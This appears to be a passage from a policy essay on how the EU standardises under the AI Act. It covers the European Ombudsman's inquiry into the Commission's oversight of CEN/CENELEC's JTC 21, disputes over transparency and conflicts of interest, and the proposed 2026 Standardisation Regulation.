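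The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked 13 questions and asked to inspect documents, including a list of the experts' employers. She wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. She also found it hard to reconcile the Commission's denial of responsibility with *James Elliott*, in which the Court expected "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies.

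The European Commission replied on 12 February 2026 that the quotation was incomplete, because its earlier answer had also mentioned its power to approve or reject finished standards. It accepted responsibility for monitoring the process and checking the final drafts. It still considered the standards bodies responsible for the technical content, and said it had no power to interfere with that content as long as the procedure and the result complied with EU law.

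The Commission listed improvements it had made since *James Elliott*. It had revised its template for standardisation requests, given officials guidance on checking standards, and begun publishing references to standards in the part of the Official Journal reserved for legislation. It also listed its handbook on standardisation, but cited the 2015 edition, published a year before the judgment.

The most practical disagreement was about the Observatory's proposal to treat JTC 21 like the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this rule would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider, and with them much of the expertise the committee needs.

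This is a good objection to banning conflicts of interest, but not to disclosing them. An engineer could declare that she works for Microsoft and carry on drafting. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. Publishing working drafts might reduce their sales, but it is hard to see how publishing a list of employers would. Privacy is a more serious concern, and the Commission had earlier given data protection as one reason for not sharing minutes. The committee could address much of this concern by publishing the number of experts from each organisation without their names.

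The European Ombudsman was not satisfied on transparency. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court had ordered access to finished standards but had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had any legal means to require more openness.

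The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to her case summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to promote transparency in the standards bodies, and suggested ways to do so.

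The Commission won on the main question, but the European Ombudsman announced the outcome two days later under a headline about the Commission being "asked to enhance transparency", which could give the impression that the complaint had succeeded. The Ombudsman's suggestions do not oblige the Commission or the standards bodies to publish anything. When she gave her favourable view of the Commission's review, only one AI standard had been through it, and that one concerns management procedures. The standards on bias and acceptable risk will be a harder test of the review.

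The Commission can put some pressure on the standards bodies. Its 2025 standardisation request already requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have helped small businesses and civil society to take part. A new request could also require them to publish the experts' affiliations. The two bodies could refuse, but the Commission could then write common specifications itself.

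### The proposed Standardisation Regulation

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the one from 2012. The Commission wants to cut the average time for producing a harmonised standard from six years to four, give people free access to these standards, widen participation, and use specifications written outside the three recognised European standards bodies.

EN 18286 took less than three and a half years, counting from the request to the citation, so the four-year target would not have helped. The standard still arrived more than a year late because the AI Act's timetable assumed much faster work. Speed can also conflict with wider participation. A consumer organisation with one AI specialist needs time to read a draft, consult its members and write comments, and a shorter schedule makes this harder unless the organisation gets more money or staff.

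Free access would make the result of *Public.Resource.Org* a general rule, so a small company would no longer have to file a request and wait for an answer. It would also make it more urgent to decide who replaces the lost sales income.

OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology, welcomed the proposal, according to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026). The organisation had complained a decade earlier that the Commission's request on privacy by design ignored the work of W3C and the IETF. Specifications from such bodies can save time, because a committee does not have to rewrite something engineers already use. But each outside body has its own rules on who may take part, and a trade union that can barely follow JTC 21 would have even more committees to watch.

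Two years before the proposal, the European consumer organisation BEUC had asked for a different kind of reform. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), it wanted the law to name subjects that standards may not settle, such as the definition of ethical values or fundamental rights. It also wanted product laws to be detailed enough that standards bodies would not have too much room for interpretation.

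A ban of this kind would keep a committee from deciding how large a gap between men and women is acceptable. But if legislators did not set a limit themselves, each provider would choose its own, without even a public enquiry. The ban would also be hard to apply to a document like prEN 18283, because even a technical-looking clause on how to calculate selection rates can determine whether a disparity appears, by specifying which applicants to include. The more detailed laws that BEUC demands would deal with this better, but legislators would have to agree on the points they have tended to leave open.

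The European Parliament and the Council must both approve the regulation before it becomes law, and they can change any part of it. Until then the 2012 rules apply, so JTC 21 will probably finish most of the AI Act standards under them.
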